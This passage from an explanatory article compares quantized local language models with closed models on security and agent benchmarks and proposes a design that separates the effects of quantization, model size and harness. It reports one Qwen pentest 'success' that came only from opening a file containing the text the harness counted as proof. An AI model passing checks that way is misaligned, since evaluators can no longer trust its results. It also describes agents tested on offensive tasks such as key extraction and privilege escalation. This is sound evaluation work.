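| EXL3 | 2.91 | 24% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% |

On AIME, the 3-bit GSQ-RCO copy scored 96.9% and the 16-bit original 97.7%, so a short mathematics test would not have revealed the damage. Kim adapted NariQ to long agent runs by tuning it on text the original model wrote during such runs. Kim works for the company that publishes NariQ and tested it with one attempt per task. The figures for the other methods come from Unsloth's own harness. Still, the 3-bit NariQ file is only 10.1 GB, and the result suggests that a copy small enough for many laptops can keep most of a model's ability on long tasks.

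In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, Nordio and Lotto (2026) tested two 4-bit Gemma 4 models that need less than 6 GB of memory on puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for school students. In the plain harness, one agent worked until it found the flag or gave up. In the segmented version, a planning agent took over after the first agent gave up. The planning agent handed each new approach to a worker with an empty context and received only a summary of the result.

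| Strategy | E2B solved | E4B solved | E4B tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, average of single runs | 14% | 23% | 2,695 |
| Plain, best of three | 22% | 35% | 7,941 |
| Plain, best of five | 25% | 41% | 13,473 |
| Plain, then segmented | 19% | 39% | 8,653 |

Most of E4B's 16-point gain with segmentation comes from spending more tokens. Three attempts without segmentation used nearly as many tokens and solved 35%. The remaining four-point difference is about as large as the spread between the three segmented runs, which solved 36%, 40% and 41%. For the smaller E2B, retrying without segmentation worked better than segmentation.

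The study tested no 16-bit versions of its models and no large model, so it can't show how quantization affected performance or how far the small models trail a large one. Nordio and Lotto also dropped five other models that, at 4 bits, kept reasoning until they filled the context window, so the published scores cover only models that didn't fail this way. Quantization may have caused the failure, or the five models may behave the same way at full precision in this harness.

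Two other tests compared a local copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the small model in Lebovic's benchmark, with closed models. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl ran it on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. The weights would need 35 GB at 8 bits each, so this copy must have used fewer bits per weight. In a review of a financial application, it reported 49 flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 43. In a voting application, Qwen reported 34 and Opus reported 26.

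Nohl warns that these are raw counts and don't show equal ability. The models also had different instructions. A cloud model wrote Qwen's prompts and divided its work into six steps with exact file paths, while Claude chose which files to examine. Splitting up the work raised Claude's count on the financial application from 22 to 43, a much larger difference than the one between the two models. The study is good evidence that a laptop model can do useful review work when a larger model directs it, without the source code leaving the machine.

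In raesene's *Pentest Tests* (2026), agents had 15 minutes to extract a private key from a misconfigured Kubernetes cluster, a system for running software across many machines. The local Qwen model succeeded in four of six scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 in all six. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would still occur about 45% of the time. Qwen did better than several newer closed models, but GPT 5.5's provider blocked all six attempts and Claude Fable 5 refused all six. One of Qwen's other apparent successes was false because Qwen had only opened a file containing the text that the harness treated as proof. The page doesn't give the precision of the local Qwen model.

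*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests the much narrower skill of turning a plain-English request into the exact command for one of 1,642 security tools. It compares models by size and training, not numerical precision. The table shows the share of commands that were completely correct, first with no help and then with documentation for 20 candidate tools.

| Model | Parameters | No help | With documentation |
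|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 20.9% | 80.9% |
| RedSage-K | 8 billion | 32.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 24.0% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 33.0% | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 41.3% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | undisclosed | 44.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 61.7% | – |

RedSage-K nearly matches DeepSeek without help, but it had trained on 3,504 examples from the same dataset and DeepSeek had not. Before that training, the model it was built from scored 19.7%. Qwen3 8B, which had no such training, falls well behind DeepSeek when it has to remember the commands but comes within four points when it can read the documentation. A harness that looks up manuals could therefore remove much of a small model's disadvantage on this task.

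GPT-5.6 Sol remains far ahead without help. Claude Opus 5 answered only 73.5% of requests and got 59.9% of those right, so its score depends on how one counts the unanswered requests.

### A design that separates the causes

To find out why a laptop model does worse than a closed one, an evaluator needs at least three versions in the same harness: the small model at 16 bits, the same model at 4 bits, and the closed model. If *S*₁₆, *S*₄ and *L* are their success rates at the same budget, the gap that people usually report is

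*L* − *S*₄ = (*L* − *S*₁₆) + (*S*₁₆ − *S*₄)

The last term is the effect of quantization. The term before it is the difference between the two models, which includes their training as well as their size. Developers usually don't disclose the size of closed models, so a comparison with one can't isolate the effect of size. To isolate it, the evaluator also needs to test a larger open-weight model from the same family and generation as the small one, with both at 16 bits. Even then, the developer may have trained the two differently.

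The success rates in this example are invented.

| Version or difference | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 4 bits | 22% | 38% |
| Small model, 16 bits | 30% | 42% |
| Larger model, same family, 16 bits | 38% | 55% |
| Closed model | 45% | 70% |
| Quantization: small at 16 bits minus small at 4 bits | 8 points | 4 points |
| Size: larger minus small, both at 16 bits | 8 points | 13 points |
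| Closed minus small at 16 bits (size and training) | 15 points | 28 points |
| Closed minus small at 4 bits (everything mixed) | 23 points | 32 points |

Testing at two budgets shows whether the effects change as runs get longer. Here, the loss from quantization halves with the larger budget, as one would expect if the 4-bit copy mainly needs more tokens to do the same work. If the loss grew instead, accumulating errors would be a likelier cause. One set of runs with the larger budget can supply both columns.

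When both models have the same token budget, the closed model leads the 4-bit model by 23 or 32 points, depending on the budget. Comparing the table's scores across budgets is misleading because the gap shrinks to 7 points when the 4-bit model has 25 million tokens (38%) and the closed model has only 5 million (45%).

A comparison can also hide a gap between models if only one of them uses an improved harness. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested older models on 12 tasks that required gaining administrator rights. With a hint for each task, Llama 3.1 8B solved 17% and GPT-4o solved 67%. Adding five techniques to the harness, such as retrieving reference material and reflecting on each result, raised Llama's score to 67%. But GPT-4o scored 67% without those techniques, and it might also have improved with them,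 since GPT-4o mini's score rose to 75% when it used them.

The hardest part is paying for enough runs. With ten scenarios and one run each, the difference between 30% and 22% has a standard error of about 20 points. That 8-point loss would reach twice its standard error only with about 240 runs per version, or 24 on each scenario. The 15-point gap to the closed model needs only about 80 runs of each model, which would cost about $1,030 for Opus 4.7 at Lebovic's price. New scenarios would be more useful than repeats of the same ten.

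Finding no significant loss doesn't show that quantization is harmless. Jang and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests to see whether they could rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction. With up to 456 runs per version, they ruled it out in seven of ten combinations of model and task area. A security study with 20 runs could rule out only very large losses.

The runs at 4 and 16 bits should use the same serving software and context window. On a laptop, the KV cache has to share memory with the weights, which limits the context window. Probst and colleagues capped the context at about 8,000 tokens for this reason. The evaluator can test the 4-bit copy once on a server with the full window and again on the laptop with whatever window fits. The difference between the two scores is the loss due to the hardware, which may be larger than the loss due to quantization.
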